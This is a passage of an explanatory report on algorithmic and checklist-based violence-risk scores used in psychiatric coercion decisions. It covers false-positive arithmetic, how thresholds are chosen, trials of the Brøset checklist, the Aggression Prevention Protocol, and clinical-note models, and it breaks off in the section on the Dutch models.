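# Algorithmic violence-risk scores in psychiatric coercion decisions: false positives, stigma and human oversight

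## Coercive measures, risk scores and their two kinds of error

Psychiatric hospitals hold and treat some patients against their will. Staff may lock a patient in a room, strap them to a bed or inject a sedative the patient has refused. The usual reason is violence that has begun or that staff expect. Many hospitals now base that expectation partly on a risk score, a number or category for how likely a patient is to become violent within a set period. Some scores come from a form on which a nurse marks six or seven behaviours, and others from software that estimates the next day's risk from the patient's electronic record.

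A risk score can flag a patient as high risk who would have harmed no one (a false positive), or fail to flag a patient who then attacks someone (a false negative). A patient may lose some liberty because of a false positive, while a false negative may result in injury or death for a nurse or fellow patient. How often each error occurs depends heavily on how rare violence is, and the harm from a false positive depends on what staff do to flagged patients.

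### The measures and the legal test

A coercive measure is an action that staff take against a patient's will. *Means of restraint in psychiatric establishments for adults* (2017), by the Council of Europe's European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, distinguishes four types of restraint. Physical restraint is holding a patient by force, mechanical restraint is immobilising them with straps or belts, chemical restraint is medicating them by force to control their behaviour, and seclusion is confining them alone in a locked room. "Forced medication" is a wider term than chemical restraint and also covers the regular treatment of an illness over the patient's objection.

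Involuntary admission, which keeps a person in hospital against their will, often makes other coercive measures possible. Swiss law, for instance, allows those measures only for involuntary patients, although a hospital can change a voluntary patient's status to involuntary during the stay (Baggio, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024, *Effect of coercive measures on mental health status in adult psychiatric populations*).

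The usual legal test for restraint and seclusion requires that serious harm be imminent and that no milder measure would prevent it. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture adds that a doctor should order each measure after an individual assessment, or at least examine the patient as soon as possible afterwards. It rejects blanket authorisation and regards restraint as a security measure without therapeutic justification. US federal guidance for hospital inspectors, *A-0164* (2008), is slightly looser. Staff need not try milder options first, but they must determine that those options would fail and that restraint carries less risk than not using it.

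The test for involuntary admission concerns harm further in the future. A Council of Europe recommendation requires "a significant risk of serious harm" to the person's own health or to others. World Health Organization guidance refers to a high probability of immediate or imminent harm and offers a separate route for severely ill people whose judgement is impaired. *A comparison of mental health legislation from diverse Commonwealth jurisdictions* compares the two texts. Italy does not include danger in its criteria, according to *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions*. Australia's mental health acts each have a harm criterion, and Ryan and Callaghan (2025), in *The meaning and clinical impact of the protection from harm criterion*, compare them by how severe and how likely the harm must be. Because "significant" and "high" don't specify a probability, a hospital that adopts a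 risk score has to choose a numerical threshold itself.

Critics of the danger criterion objected to false positives without any reference to software. *Compulsory admissions of patients with mental disorders*, a review of law in 40 European countries, reports their argument that the criterion lets the state detain many ill people who would never have become dangerous in the hope of catching the few who would.

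Some lawyers reject psychiatric coercion altogether. The UN committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities reads it as banning involuntary admission and treatment, whatever the safeguards. *A Vote Against Making Things Worse* (Heuwing, 2026) contrasts this with the European approach of regulating coercion. In January 2026 the Council of Europe's parliamentarians voted against a draft treaty that would have regulated it further. Their opinion, *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2026), describes phasing out involuntary measures as the ultimate objective but accepts the need for a framework for exceptional, last-resort cases. On the UN committee's reading, no score could be accurate enough to justify a forced admission, so the question of accuracy arises only for those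 who accept that coercion is sometimes lawful.

### How common the measures are

*Prevalence and variability of restrictive care practice use* (Belayneh, Chavulak and colleagues, 2024) pooled 77 studies of adult inpatients and found that, on average, 14.4% of patients experienced physical restraint, 15.8% seclusion and 25.7% chemical restraint. These averages are a poor guide to the rates on any particular ward, because chance did not explain over 99% of the variation between studies.

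Some of the variation comes from differing definitions. Only 19 of the 95 studies in *Variations in definitions used for describing restrictive care practices* defined chemical restraint. A South African study, *Utilisation of coercive measures in involuntary patients admitted to two psychiatric hospitals*, counted every patient whom staff had sedated by injection and reported a rate of 73%.

Local habit and law seem to account for most of the rest. Denmark does not permit seclusion. In *Mechanical restraint in inpatient psychiatric settings*, Whiting, Lewis and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent studies in which mechanical restraint affected anywhere from under 1% to 51% of patients or admissions. They attribute this range mostly to differences in standard protocols. Rates also vary widely within one provincial health system. In *Factors associated with seclusion and restraint on admission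 to forensic psychiatric hospitals*, Ham, Kim and Hilton (2025) followed 7,635 patients in Ontario's ten forensic hospitals, which treat people sent by the courts. Staff secluded 30.2% of these patients within three days of arrival, with rates ranging from 13.6% at one hospital to 64.2% at another. Two patients with the same score can therefore be treated very differently at different hospitals.

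### What the measures do to patients

The best evidence on physical harm comes from Denmark, where hospitals must register every coercive episode. Baandrup and Kruse (2024), in *Investigating the association of mechanical restraint with somatic harmful outcomes*, linked that register to national health records for 35,665 adults who had experienced some form of coercion between 2007 and 2018. Staff had strapped 13,022 of them to a bed at least once. For each of these patients, the main analysis compared the 30 days after a restraint with all other days. Comparing patients with themselves removes the influence of traits that stay constant, such as sex or a long-standing smoking habit.

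| Event within 30 days of mechanical restraint | Relative risk | Restraints per additional event |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 5.5 | 4,043 |
| Pneumonia | 5.5 | 3,945 |
| Blood clot | 4.4 | 8,231 |
| Injury | 2.3 | 3,240 |

So the relative increase is large and the absolute one small. It is unclear how much of the increase the restraint caused. When Baandrup and Kruse compared restrained patients with those who had experienced only other kinds of coercion, the differences disappeared, and the unrestrained group had the higher risk of injury. They argue that both groups are in poor health, and that a risk lasting 30 days is easily obscured in twelve years of follow-up. That is reasonable, but comparing patients with themselves cannot remove the effect of factors that change from week to week. A chest infection, for example, can make a patient confused and agitated, leading to both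 the restraint and the recorded pneumonia. Longer restraint was associated with more cardiac arrests, injuries and deaths, which fits a causal effect but would also fit if the sickest patients were restrained longest. The register may also understate the harm, because it misses many events that psychiatric wards treat themselves. In an earlier series, doctors tested all 181 restrained patients for clots and found them in 11.6%, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have had clots anyway.

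The largest mental health study, by Baggio and colleagues, covered every adult psychiatric hospital in Switzerland that provided acute care and used coercion between 2019 and 2021. Of about 204,000 stays, 9.2% involved seclusion, restraint or forced medication. Because no ethics committee would let researchers coerce patients at random, Baggio and colleagues emulated a trial. They estimated how likely coercion was from each patient's recorded traits, then weighted the stays so that the coerced and uncoerced groups resembled each other on those traits. Before weighting, the groups differed most in aggression at admission, by more than one standard deviation.

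After weighting, coerced patients left hospital with worse scores on a 48-point scale of psychiatric and social problems. The gap was 1.6 points for seclusion, 2.0 for forced medication, 2.8 for restraint and 1.9 for any measure. Baggio and colleagues call the effects small and concede that causation may run the other way, because a patient who deteriorates in the third week is more likely to be coerced then, and admission data don't capture that deterioration. The study gives no sign of a therapeutic benefit, but it is weaker evidence of lasting harm than its size suggests.

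Patients' accounts cover some of what the scale omits. Whiting and colleagues describe an Austrian study in which about half of restrained patients reported high perceived coercion and a quarter had probable post-traumatic stress disorder. They also describe a randomised trial comparing mechanical restraint with seclusion, in which patients rated the two similarly after four weeks. About 18 months later, those who had been mechanically restrained gave more negative ratings on six of nine questions.

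Restraint can also injure staff. Baandrup and Kruse cite a large American state hospital where one restraint in five injured either the patient or a member of staff. Some restraints are also unlawful. A Danish study of complaints, also cited by Whiting and colleagues, found that roughly one restrained patient in six complained, and that for about one in 25 the authorities later judged the restraint unlawful, typically because no one could show violence or a threat.

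### Four kinds of score

An actuarial tool uses a fixed formula to add up weighted facts about a person, such as age or past violence. It then gives the rate at which people with the same total became violent in the group used to develop the tool. The clinician supplies the facts but does not adjust the result.

Structured professional judgement also uses a list of facts, but the clinician draws the conclusion. The V-RISK-10, a screen for acute psychiatric patients, has ten items on the patient's history, present condition and future circumstances, and the clinician then forms an overall view of the risk. *Better safe than sorry*, a study of the V-RISK-10 in use, notes that most such tools also let the user add considerations missing from the list.

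Ward checklists record a patient's current behaviour. The seven-item DASA-IV gives one point each for behaviours such as irritability, a negative attitude and verbal threats. A total of 0 or 1 means low risk, 2 or 3 moderate, and anything above 3 high. The scoring is actuarial, but the behaviours it counts change from day to day, and so does the total. The best-known ward checklist is the six-item Brøset Violence Checklist, and researchers in Switzerland and the Netherlands have run trials to test whether using it reduces coercion.

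A record-based model is a statistical or machine-learning program that computes the score from the electronic record, so nobody fills in a form. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, PRIME, built at a large psychiatric hospital in Ontario. PRIME divides each patient's stay into 24-hour blocks and summarises each block in 40 features, including diagnoses, medication, sleep, vital signs and earlier incidents. A neural network designed for sequences uses up to seven days of these blocks to estimate the chance of an adverse event in the next 24 hours.

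Dolatabadi and colleagues trained PRIME to predict any mental health event in the hospital's incident log, a category that includes self-harm and suicide attempts as well as violence. A ward that read a high PRIME score as a prediction of violence alone would therefore overestimate the danger to staff. In live use, the network also takes its estimate from the previous day as an input, so a false alarm on Monday can raise the score on Tuesday.

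### From the record to the ward

The path from a risk score to a decision is easiest to follow in Malmö, Sweden, where two psychiatric emergency units introduced the V-RISK-10 for new admissions in 2023. In *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening*, Lindkvist, Håkansson and Garpenhag (2026) interviewed two developers of the scheme and four staff who used it. These six people knew first-hand how scores fed into decisions, but they mostly described worries rather than effects they had observed, and so few interviews cannot establish how often anything happens.

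The screen starts with the facts available at admission, which may be few. One interviewee said that staff sometimes rate an unknown patient as high risk "just to be safe", so a lack of information is recorded as danger. The result goes into the record under the code "Danger assessment", a label one of the developers regretted because the screen rates a current situation, not a person. A high result should prompt a closer assessment with the Brøset checklist, so the score's clearest effect is on whom staff watch more closely.

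At handover, colleagues who have never met the patient learn the risk category before they learn much else, and staff on other units may not know that the result applies only to the current episode of care. One staff member said that a high score leaves people "wound up" when they enter the patient's room, and thought they might then provoke behaviour that had not been there before. Another feared that colleagues would resort to coercion sooner, and that a flagged patient might no longer be offered a treatment such as a short programme for people who have attempted suicide.

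The order for seclusion or restraint comes last and legally rests on a doctor's assessment of imminent harm. A 24-hour probability of violence does not show whether an attack is about to happen, how serious it would be, or whether a quiet talk would prevent it. The score can still influence the order indirectly, because a doctor who has heard "high risk" at the handover may interpret a raised voice differently from one who has not. The early steps are also harder to trace with a record-based model, since no member of staff chose the ratings and a nurse may not know which entry raised the score.

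### Counting the errors

Suppose a ward scores its patients every day, and patients become violent on 20 of 1,000 patient-days. The base rate, the share of patient-days with violence, is then 2%. Suppose also that the score has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the violent days, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it leaves 80% of the non-violent days unflagged. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, here 20%.

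The score flags 16 of the 20 violent days and misses 4. It also flags 196 of the 980 non-violent days. Staff therefore receive 212 flags, of which 16 are correct. This share, the positive predictive value, is 7.5%. On a ward for more disturbed patients, where the base rate is 10%, the same score has a much higher positive predictive value.

| Per 1,000 patient-days | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% |
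|---|---|---|
| Violent days | 20 | 100 |
| True flags | 16 | 80 |
| False flags | 196 | 180 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7.5% | 30.8% |

The score is the same in both columns, but at the lower base rate there are more days without violence on which it can raise a false flag. Even at a 10% base rate, more than two in three flags are false.

The realistic base rate depends on whether violence is counted per stay or per day. Baandrup and Kruse cite a mean of 17% for the share of patients in acute wards who become violent, with a range of 3% to 44%. That figure covers a whole stay, and most days of a stay are quiet even for a patient who is violent once. Dolatabadi and colleagues counted 2,106 adverse events, including self-harm, in 48,313 patient-days in 2024, or about 4.4%. At that rate, about 15% of the flags from a score with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity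 would be correct. The events were also concentrated in a minority of patients, as 70% of all patients in the study had none.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, the score above which a patient counts as high risk. A lower threshold catches more violent cases but raises more false alarms. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violent case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. PRIME reached 0.81 to 0.83 on the 2024 data, against 0.61 for the DASA-IV, but the comparison favors PRIME because the outcome included self-harm and the DASA-IV covers only aggression. Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. PRIME's AUC was 0.84 for White patients and 0.69 for Black patients.

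A model with an AUC above 0.8 can still miss most of the events it is meant to predict. In earlier tests on patients it had not seen in training, PRIME identified about three quarters of the events. On the 2024 data, it identified only 30% at the threshold in use. It still ranked patients almost as well as before, so a ward that knew only the AUC would not have noticed the drop.

Calibration, a separate property, is how closely predicted risks match the rates that staff later observe. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about ten of them should have an event. Dolatabadi and colleagues report good calibration and a Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, where zero is perfect) of 0.036. That score is low partly because events are rare. If the 2,106 events all fell on different patient-days, a program that assigned every patient a 4.4% risk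 every day would score about 0.042 without distinguishing between patients.

### Where to draw the line

Calibration matters most for the choice of a threshold, because that choice compares a predicted risk with a judgement about costs. Let p be the predicted risk, C_FP the cost of a needless intervention and C_FN the cost of a missed assault. If staff flag the patient, the intervention is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If they do not, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when the second quantity exceeds the first, and this rearranges to:

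**flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

If a missed assault counts as nine times worse than a needless intervention, the threshold for flagging a patient is a predicted risk of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if a missed assault counts as 99 times worse, and rises to 50% if the two errors count equally. Data cannot settle the ratio. A software supplier that ships a model with a preset threshold has chosen a ratio, even if nobody discussed it.

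The nine-to-one ratio counts a needless intervention as one unit of harm and a missed assault as nine. In the worked example, at the 2% base rate, the score produces 196 units from false flags and 36 from the four missed cases, 232 in all. If the ward flagged nobody, it would have 20 assaults, or 180 units, so the score would leave it worse off despite its respectable accuracy. At the 10% base rate, the score reduces the harm from 900 units to 360. The break-even base rate is about 2.7%. Below that, the ward should raise the threshold until the patients just above it have a 10% risk, and accept that it will miss more cases.

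The formula also assumes that a flag prevents the assault, which is often untrue. If the intervention stops only half of the assaults that would have occurred, missing a case adds only half as much harm compared with flagging it. The nine becomes 4.5, and the threshold rises to about 18%. The argument for a low threshold therefore depends partly on evidence that the intervention works.

The two errors harm different people, although the formula adds C_FP and C_FN as if one person bore both. The flagged patient bears most of the harm of a false positive. A false negative can harm a nurse, another patient or, after discharge, strangers, as in the Nottingham killings of 2023. It can also harm the violent patient, who may face coercion and prosecution for violence that better care might have prevented. Staff usually set the threshold, and they have a legitimate reason to set it low because a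 missed case can put them at risk. Patients seldom have any part in the choice.

The size of C_FP depends on how staff respond to a flag. If a nurse sits down with the patient to ask what is wrong, and a needless talk is a fiftieth as bad as a missed assault, the threshold is about 2%, and nearly every false alarm is acceptable on most wards. If staff seclude the patient, and a needless seclusion is a third as bad as a missed assault, the threshold is 25%. The average flagged patient falls far short of that level at the 2% base rate, where 7.5% of flags are right, and only just exceeds it at the 10% base rate, where 30.8% are right. The two responses need different thresholds, so a hospital that sets its cut-off for conversations is not justified in using the same flag for seclusion.

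The Malmö developers saw this and did not tie their screening to any repressive measure. One of the staff whom Lindkvist and colleagues interviewed therefore thought a mistaken "high" mattered little, since nobody would mistreat the patient, and that a mistaken "low" was probably worse. That reasoning is sound if a flag leads only to better preparation. The colleague who expected quicker coercion assumed that flags would come to lead to more than that.

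## The Brøset checklist trials in Switzerland and the Netherlands

Two randomised trials of a checklist used by nurses suggest that risk scores can reduce coercion, although one of the Malmö staff expected them to make colleagues quicker to use it. In the Swiss trial (Abderhalden, 2008), wards that scored their new patients used coercive measures less often than before. In the Dutch trial (van de Sande, 2011), patients spent far fewer hours in seclusion. According to *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints*, a scoping review, these trials provide almost all the evidence that measures aimed at individual patients reduce aggression. Both trials are small, and neither was designed to show which part of the procedure worked.

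### Two checklists and their accuracy

Both trials used the Brøset Violence Checklist, developed in Norway. A nurse marks whether the patient shows confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats or attacks on objects. Each behaviour scores one point, and the total, from 0 to 6, applies to the next 24 hours. *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a study of Danish forensic wards, summarises the standard guidance. A total of 0 means low risk. A total of 1 or 2 means moderate risk, and staff should take preventive measures. A total of 3 or more means high risk, and staff should act immediately and activate their plans for managing an attack.

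Three of the six items are themselves aggressive acts, so a high total often means that the patient is already aggressive. Injuries also occur when the total is low. *Aligning Assessment With Intervention*, an account of a project to improve one hospital's use of the checklist, cites a workplace safety report that documented 107 injuries. The patient had scored 0 in 40 of these cases and 1 in another 16. It is unclear from these figures whether nurses had scored the patients carelessly or the patients had given no warning.

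The Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA) was developed at a secure hospital in Melbourne and is also used to assess the risk of violence over the next 24 hours. Its seven items are irritability, impulsivity, negative attitudes, verbal threats, unwillingness to follow directions, sensitivity to perceived provocation, and anger when staff deny a request. Several of these describe friction with staff as much as the patient's own state, so social factors can raise a rating. The developers advise immediate intervention at 4 points or more, but for years the tool had no guidance on how to intervene. Hospitals also use different cut-offs for the lower risk bands. A patient with one point is at low risk under the cut-offs that a Toronto hospital treats as standard, but at moderate risk under those used in Melbourne.

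The largest test of the DASA's accuracy took place at the Toronto hospital. Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings*, followed 3,819 adults for up to 60 days after admission and checked whether each of 88,124 daily scores preceded the patient's first violent incident. Verbal aggression counted as violence, and one patient in six had an incident. The AUC was 0.73 overall, 0.75 on acute units and 0.66 on geriatric units, where most patients had dementia or a similar disorder.

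| DASA score | Scores recorded | Followed by a first violent incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 69,634 | 217 (0.3%) |
| 2–3 | 11,747 | 172 (1.5%) |
| 4–7 | 6,743 | 245 (3.6%) |
| 6–7 only | 2,184 | 102 (4.7%) |

A threshold of 4 therefore caught 39% of the incidents and flagged 7% of the days without one. More than 96% of its flags were false. The true risk was probably somewhat higher than the table suggests, because nurses act on high scores. Moscovici and colleagues found that 59% of patients with a high score received extra medication for agitation or aggression, against 14% of those with a low score. Even if the staff's response prevented half of all incidents, the risk at a score of 6 or 7 would be only about 9%.

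Under the earlier assumptions about the relative harms of false alarms and missed violence, a DASA score of 4 or more indicates a risk above the 2% needed to justify talking to a patient, but no score indicates a risk near the 25% needed to justify seclusion. Whether a checklist this accurate reduces coercion therefore depends on whether staff use it to approach patients early or to seclude them.

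### The Swiss trial

Abderhalden, Needham and colleagues (2006) developed the Swiss form of the checklist in *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist*. This form adds the nurse's overall impression of the danger, marked on a slide rule, and the total score runs from 0 to 12. The form gives risk as the share of patients who will attack someone during the next shift, which is fewer than 1 in 100 for scores of 0 to 3, about 1 in 10 for scores of 7 to 9, and 1 in 4 for scores of 10 or more.

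The group then invited all 86 eligible acute wards in German-speaking Switzerland to join a trial, and 62 declined. The part of the trial that tested the checklist randomly assigned four wards to use it and five to a waiting list. Five more wards joined on the condition that they could use the checklist without randomization. Every ward recorded its incidents for three months. For the next three months, nurses on the checklist wards scored each new patient twice a day during the first three days in hospital. The 14 wards admitted 2,364 patients between 2002 and 2004.

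The researchers suggested that staff discuss preventive measures from a printed list when a patient scored 7 to 9 points, and recommended a consultation of the whole team at 10 or more. The list began with observation, conversation and a walk outdoors and ended with seclusion, injection and physical restraint, so the procedure allowed coercion.

| Events per 100 patient-days, before → during | Drew the checklist (4 wards) | Control (5 wards) | Chose the checklist (5 wards) |
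|---|---|---|---|
| Severe aggression | 1.33 → 0.78 | 1.12 → 0.95 | 0.83 → 0.40 |
| Physical attacks | 0.84 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.73 → 0.26 |
| Coercive measures | 2.40 → 1.75 | 1.09 → 1.20 | 1.43 → 0.57 |

Coercion fell by 27% on the wards randomly assigned to use the checklist and rose by 10% on the control wards. Severe aggression fell by 41% on the checklist wards and by 15% on the control wards. The most severe incidents did not become less frequent, perhaps because talking to a patient does little to prevent them.

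The published analysis reports p < 0.001 for each difference, but the counts do not support that much certainty. If all events were independent, the counts would imply that coercion fell by 34% relative to the control wards (95% confidence interval 6% to 54%) and severe aggression by 31% (95% confidence interval from a 56% fall to a 6% rise). The real uncertainty is greater, because one patient can account for many events and nine wards are too few to average out the differences between them.

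### The Dutch trial

The Dutch trial covered 597 patients over 40 weeks on four acute wards in Rotterdam, with 36 beds in total. After ten weeks of ordinary care, the researchers randomly assigned two wards to use the Crisis Monitor for the remaining 30 weeks and two to continue relying on unstructured clinical judgement. The Crisis Monitor combined the Brøset checklist and a short scale of everyday functioning, which nurses completed daily throughout each patient's stay, with four longer scales completed weekly. The team discussed the ratings every day.

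Aggressive incidents fell from 4.9 to 1.7 a week on the Crisis Monitor wards and rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on the control wards. The incident rate per patient-day on the Crisis Monitor wards was 1.12 times the control wards' rate at the start (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.76) and 0.36 times at the end (0.26 to 0.50). The time patients spent in seclusion fell by 45% relative to the control wards.

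The number of seclusions fell by 15% relative to the control wards, which is well within the range of chance, and there was no sign that fewer patients were secluded. But seclusions became shorter on the Crisis Monitor wards. Their average length, calculated by dividing the hours by the episodes, fell from 28 hours before the change to 17 hours after it, while the average on the control wards stayed at 29 or 30 hours.

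The Swiss wards used coercion less often, while the Dutch wards used seclusion about as often but ended it sooner. Part of the difference comes from what each team measured. The Swiss researchers counted forced injections, seclusions and restraints together and did not analyse how long they lasted. The Dutch researchers measured only seclusion, so their results do not show whether staff gave more or fewer forced injections. Swiss nurses also scored patients only during their first three days in hospital, whereas Dutch nurses scored them throughout their stay, including in seclusion, when a falling score gave the team a reason to end it. The Dutch researchers think this probably explains the shorter seclusions, though they did not record why staff ended each one.

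Neither trial followed the patients whom the checklist wrongly flagged as likely to become violent. The results are totals for whole wards, and a ward can use less coercion even if some of these patients are coerced more.

### Few wards and hopeful staff

With so few wards, randomisation left the groups unbalanced. All four Swiss wards assigned to the checklist had rated aggression as a big or very big problem beforehand, compared with two of the five control wards. Their coercion rate was more than twice that of the control wards at the start and still higher at the end. In Rotterdam, 88% of patients on the Crisis Monitor wards were there involuntarily at baseline, compared with 43% on the control wards.

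Wards that start from an unusually bad period tend to improve whatever anyone does, which could explain some of the Swiss result. It explains the five volunteer wards poorly, because their rate of severe aggression was below average at the start and still fell by half, while their coercion fell by 60%. These wards differed from the others in that their staff wanted the checklist. Ward culture therefore seems to be part of the effect, and a hospital that imposes the checklist on reluctant nurses should expect smaller reductions than either trial found.

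Staff on the checklist wards knew which group they were in and also recorded the outcomes. A nurse who hopes the checklist works may leave a minor incident unrecorded. The Swiss researchers checked for this by reading the notes for 460 randomly chosen patient-days, and found five unreported incidents, all minor. In Rotterdam a specialist nurse visited twice a day to monitor the records, and Dutch law requires hospitals to report every seclusion. Under-reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, at least for the more serious events.

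These checks do not remove the effect of expectations on staff behaviour. A team that expects fewer attacks may seclude patients less for that reason alone. Patients still benefit, but the benefit may fade once the researchers leave. The trials lasted three months in Switzerland and 30 weeks in Rotterdam, which is too short to show whether it does.

A larger trial of a different method suggests that a firm answer may take more than 18 wards. *Exploring the Impact of Safewards on Aggression and Coercion* reports a Swedish trial, with 18 wards in its analysis, of a programme that changes how staff and patients deal with each other and involves no risk score. Coercion after the programme was 31% lower than the comparison wards' trend would predict, but the confidence interval ran from 63% lower to 29% higher. An effect about as large as the Swiss one was therefore indistinguishable from no effect,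 even with twice as many wards.

### Joining the score to an agreed response

Experience with the DASA suggests that a score alone does little to reduce aggression. Forensicare, the Melbourne service where Ogloff and Daffern developed the tool, says it reliably predicts aggression but does not reduce it.

In *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score*, Kaunomäki, Jokela and colleagues (2017) studied a Finnish acute ward that had introduced the DASA without rules for responding to it. They read the notes that followed each of 217 high scores over six months. Staff responded to 91% of the scores. The most common response was a sedative or other drug by mouth (134 times), followed by seclusion (63) and a focused talk with a nurse (43). The ward recorded only 22 violent incidents in the same period. Some of the seclusions may have prevented further violence, but a patient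 with a high score was much more likely to be secluded than most patients on the ward.

Kaunomäki and colleagues then compared each high score with the next day's score. Neither coercion, extra medication nor talking with a nurse was associated with a lower score. Only a mixed group of other responses was, with a drop of 0.7 points. This group included walks, daily activities and visits from relatives, but also medication changes and firm words about ward rules. Staff may also have offered walks to patients who were already calming down, so the result is suggestive at best.

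Tessa Maguire and colleagues in Melbourne built the Aggression Prevention Protocol to guide how nurses respond to a risk score. It matches seven common nursing interventions to the DASA's three risk bands. At low risk, nurses offer one-to-one time, reassurance or distraction, such as music or exercise. At moderate risk, they add de-escalation, which means calming the patient by talking. The protocol reserves limit setting, extra medication and closer observation for high risk. The seven interventions do not include seclusion or restraint.

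Maguire, Daffern and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the impact of an electronic application of the Dynamic Appraisal*, first tried the protocol on one forensic unit for women. Verbal aggression, extra medication, seclusion and restraint all fell, but there was no control group. Griffith, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *A Clinical Decision Support System to Prevent Aggression and Reduce Restrictive Practices*, then ran a randomised test on two men's units at the same service. Both units used an electronic DASA for two months. One unit then added the protocol for two months while the other continued with the score alone. After a two-month gap, the units swapped.

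In the months with the protocol, the odds of an aggressive incident on a given day were 44% lower than at baseline (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.70). The odds of extra medication were 36% lower (0.64, 0.50 to 0.83), and nurses recorded far more reassurance, distraction and one-to-one time. Seclusions fell from 22.3 to 16.2 per 1,000 patient-days, with no reported significance test. Physical aggression was too rare to analyse. The published analysis compares the protocol months with baseline rather than with the other unit over the same months, which loses much of the benefit of randomising. With only two units, any other change on either one could also have affected the result.

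Later results, from two non-randomised studies, point in the same direction but are weaker. After introducing the DASA and the protocol on forensic and general adult units, Duivesteyn and colleagues reported 26% fewer restraints and seclusions and 51% fewer hours of seclusion. *Using a short‐term risk assessment and compassion focused staff support groups* (Lawrence, Stubbings and Watt, 2025) reports reductions on some of five wards, but not consistently, after a Welsh secure service combined the DASA with support groups for staff.

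Finland is now testing the combination outside forensic care. *Co-Design in the Adaptation of a Clinical Decision Support System* (Anttila, Ameel and colleagues, 2025) reports that nurses had come to see the DASA as "just another form to fill out", so the researchers adapted the Melbourne software with nurses and former patients. In *A Mixed Methods Feasibility Study of a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ameel, Talja and colleagues, 2026), four units tried it for two weeks. Nurses found it easy to use and documented more preventive work, although one unit for older adults thought the risk score impractical. The main Finnish trial measures violence against staff and coercion for three months before and after the change, with no control group, according to the registry entry reproduced on the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2024). The team has not yet published results on either outcome.

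### Prediction, attention or response

In Switzerland, staff on the checklist wards began estimating each patient's risk, looking closely at every new patient twice a day, and discussing what to do about high scores. The researchers could not separate the effects of these three changes and did not record which measures staff took.

The Melbourne trial comes closest to separating the effect of the response from the effects of prediction and attention. Nurses scored every patient daily both with and without the protocol, so prediction and attention stayed roughly constant and only the agreed response changed. If the fall in aggression is real, the response produced it. The Finnish ward supports the same reading, since its staff predicted violence and then mostly used medication and seclusion. Griffith and colleagues also point to two earlier randomised trials, of Safewards and of a method for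 recognising a patient's early warning signs, in which aggression fell although neither method matched responses to a risk score.

This evidence supports a modest case for scoring. A checklist reduces coercion when it prompts staff to do something mild while the patient is still only irritable. The score matters because it triggers that response and gives nurses on different shifts a common language, and it need not be very accurate to do either. If the score is a false positive, the patient gets an unnecessary walk or chat.

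Prediction may still be useful in two ways. No trial has compared the protocol with and without a score, so the score may help staff spend their time on the right patients. And if the Dutch wards did end seclusions earlier because scores had fallen, it helped staff to know that a patient was no longer dangerous.

Mild responses also require skill. Maguire, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Nurses and Consumer Consultants Perspectives*, interviewed 14 nurses and three advisers who had themselves used mental health services. The interviewees described colleagues who freeze at the name of a patient who once assaulted someone, and nurses who approach patients in a state that makes matters worse. Even when a protocol calls for reassuring the patient, the result depends on whether the nurse is calm enough to do it.

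### Scores without a nurse

A record-based model supplies only a prediction. A nurse has to watch a patient to mark them as irritable, and the mark already suggests asking what is wrong, whereas a model's output of, say, 12% doesn't suggest any particular response. A ward that installs such a model and changes nothing else recreates the conditions of the Finnish ward, with less attention to the patient. The Swiss and Dutch results give no reason to expect less coercion on such a ward.

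PRIME, the Ontario model, ranked patients more accurately than the DASA did, but the trials' benefits probably did not come from accurate ranking. Better ranking would save nurses some time and spare some patients an unnecessary approach from staff. Accuracy would matter far more if staff responded to flags with seclusion, but at ordinary rates of violence, most flags from even a much better model would still be false alarms.

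An automated model has the practical advantage that nurses don't need to complete a form. At the Melbourne hospital, nurses had completed earlier versions of the DASA only 60% of the time, although hospital policy required it, and the rate passed 85% when the form moved onto the nursing-station computers. A model also removes the opportunity for nurses to alter a checklist score to fit what they have already decided. If the ward keeps the Aggression Prevention Protocol and lets the model's flag trigger it, much of the benefit could remain, provided that nurses still go and see the patient before choosing a response.

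The Dutch benefit looks harder to transfer to a model because it depended on noticing that a secluded patient had calmed down, which a nurse can see through the window. A model uses only what staff have entered, and PRIME also includes the previous day's estimate in each new one, so its score may stay high after the patient has settled. Hospitals could test this by giving every ward the same protocol, randomly assigning wards to use a nurse's score or a model's, and counting both the seclusions and their hours.

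## Dutch models that read clinical notes, and their trial on two wards

Nurses on psychiatric wards write a few lines about every patient in every shift. Dutch researchers set out to compute a violence-risk score from these notes, so that staff would not have to fill in another form. In results published in 2019, their scores were about as accurate as the established instruments. In 2022 a Dutch hospital tried a similar model in two of its clinics, but staff did not use its scores in their decisions.

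### From a nurse's note to a number

Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, used records of about 3,200 admissions each from the psychiatry department of the university hospital in Utrecht and a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area. For every admission, they combined the notes that nurses and psychiatrists had written from four weeks before admission to the end of the first day, typically about 2,000 words. They labelled an admission as violent if staff incident reports showed at least one incident after the first day and within four weeks. Incidents included verbal threats but not self-harm or vandalism. In Utrecht 9.1% of admissions were violent, and in Rotterdam 7.7%.

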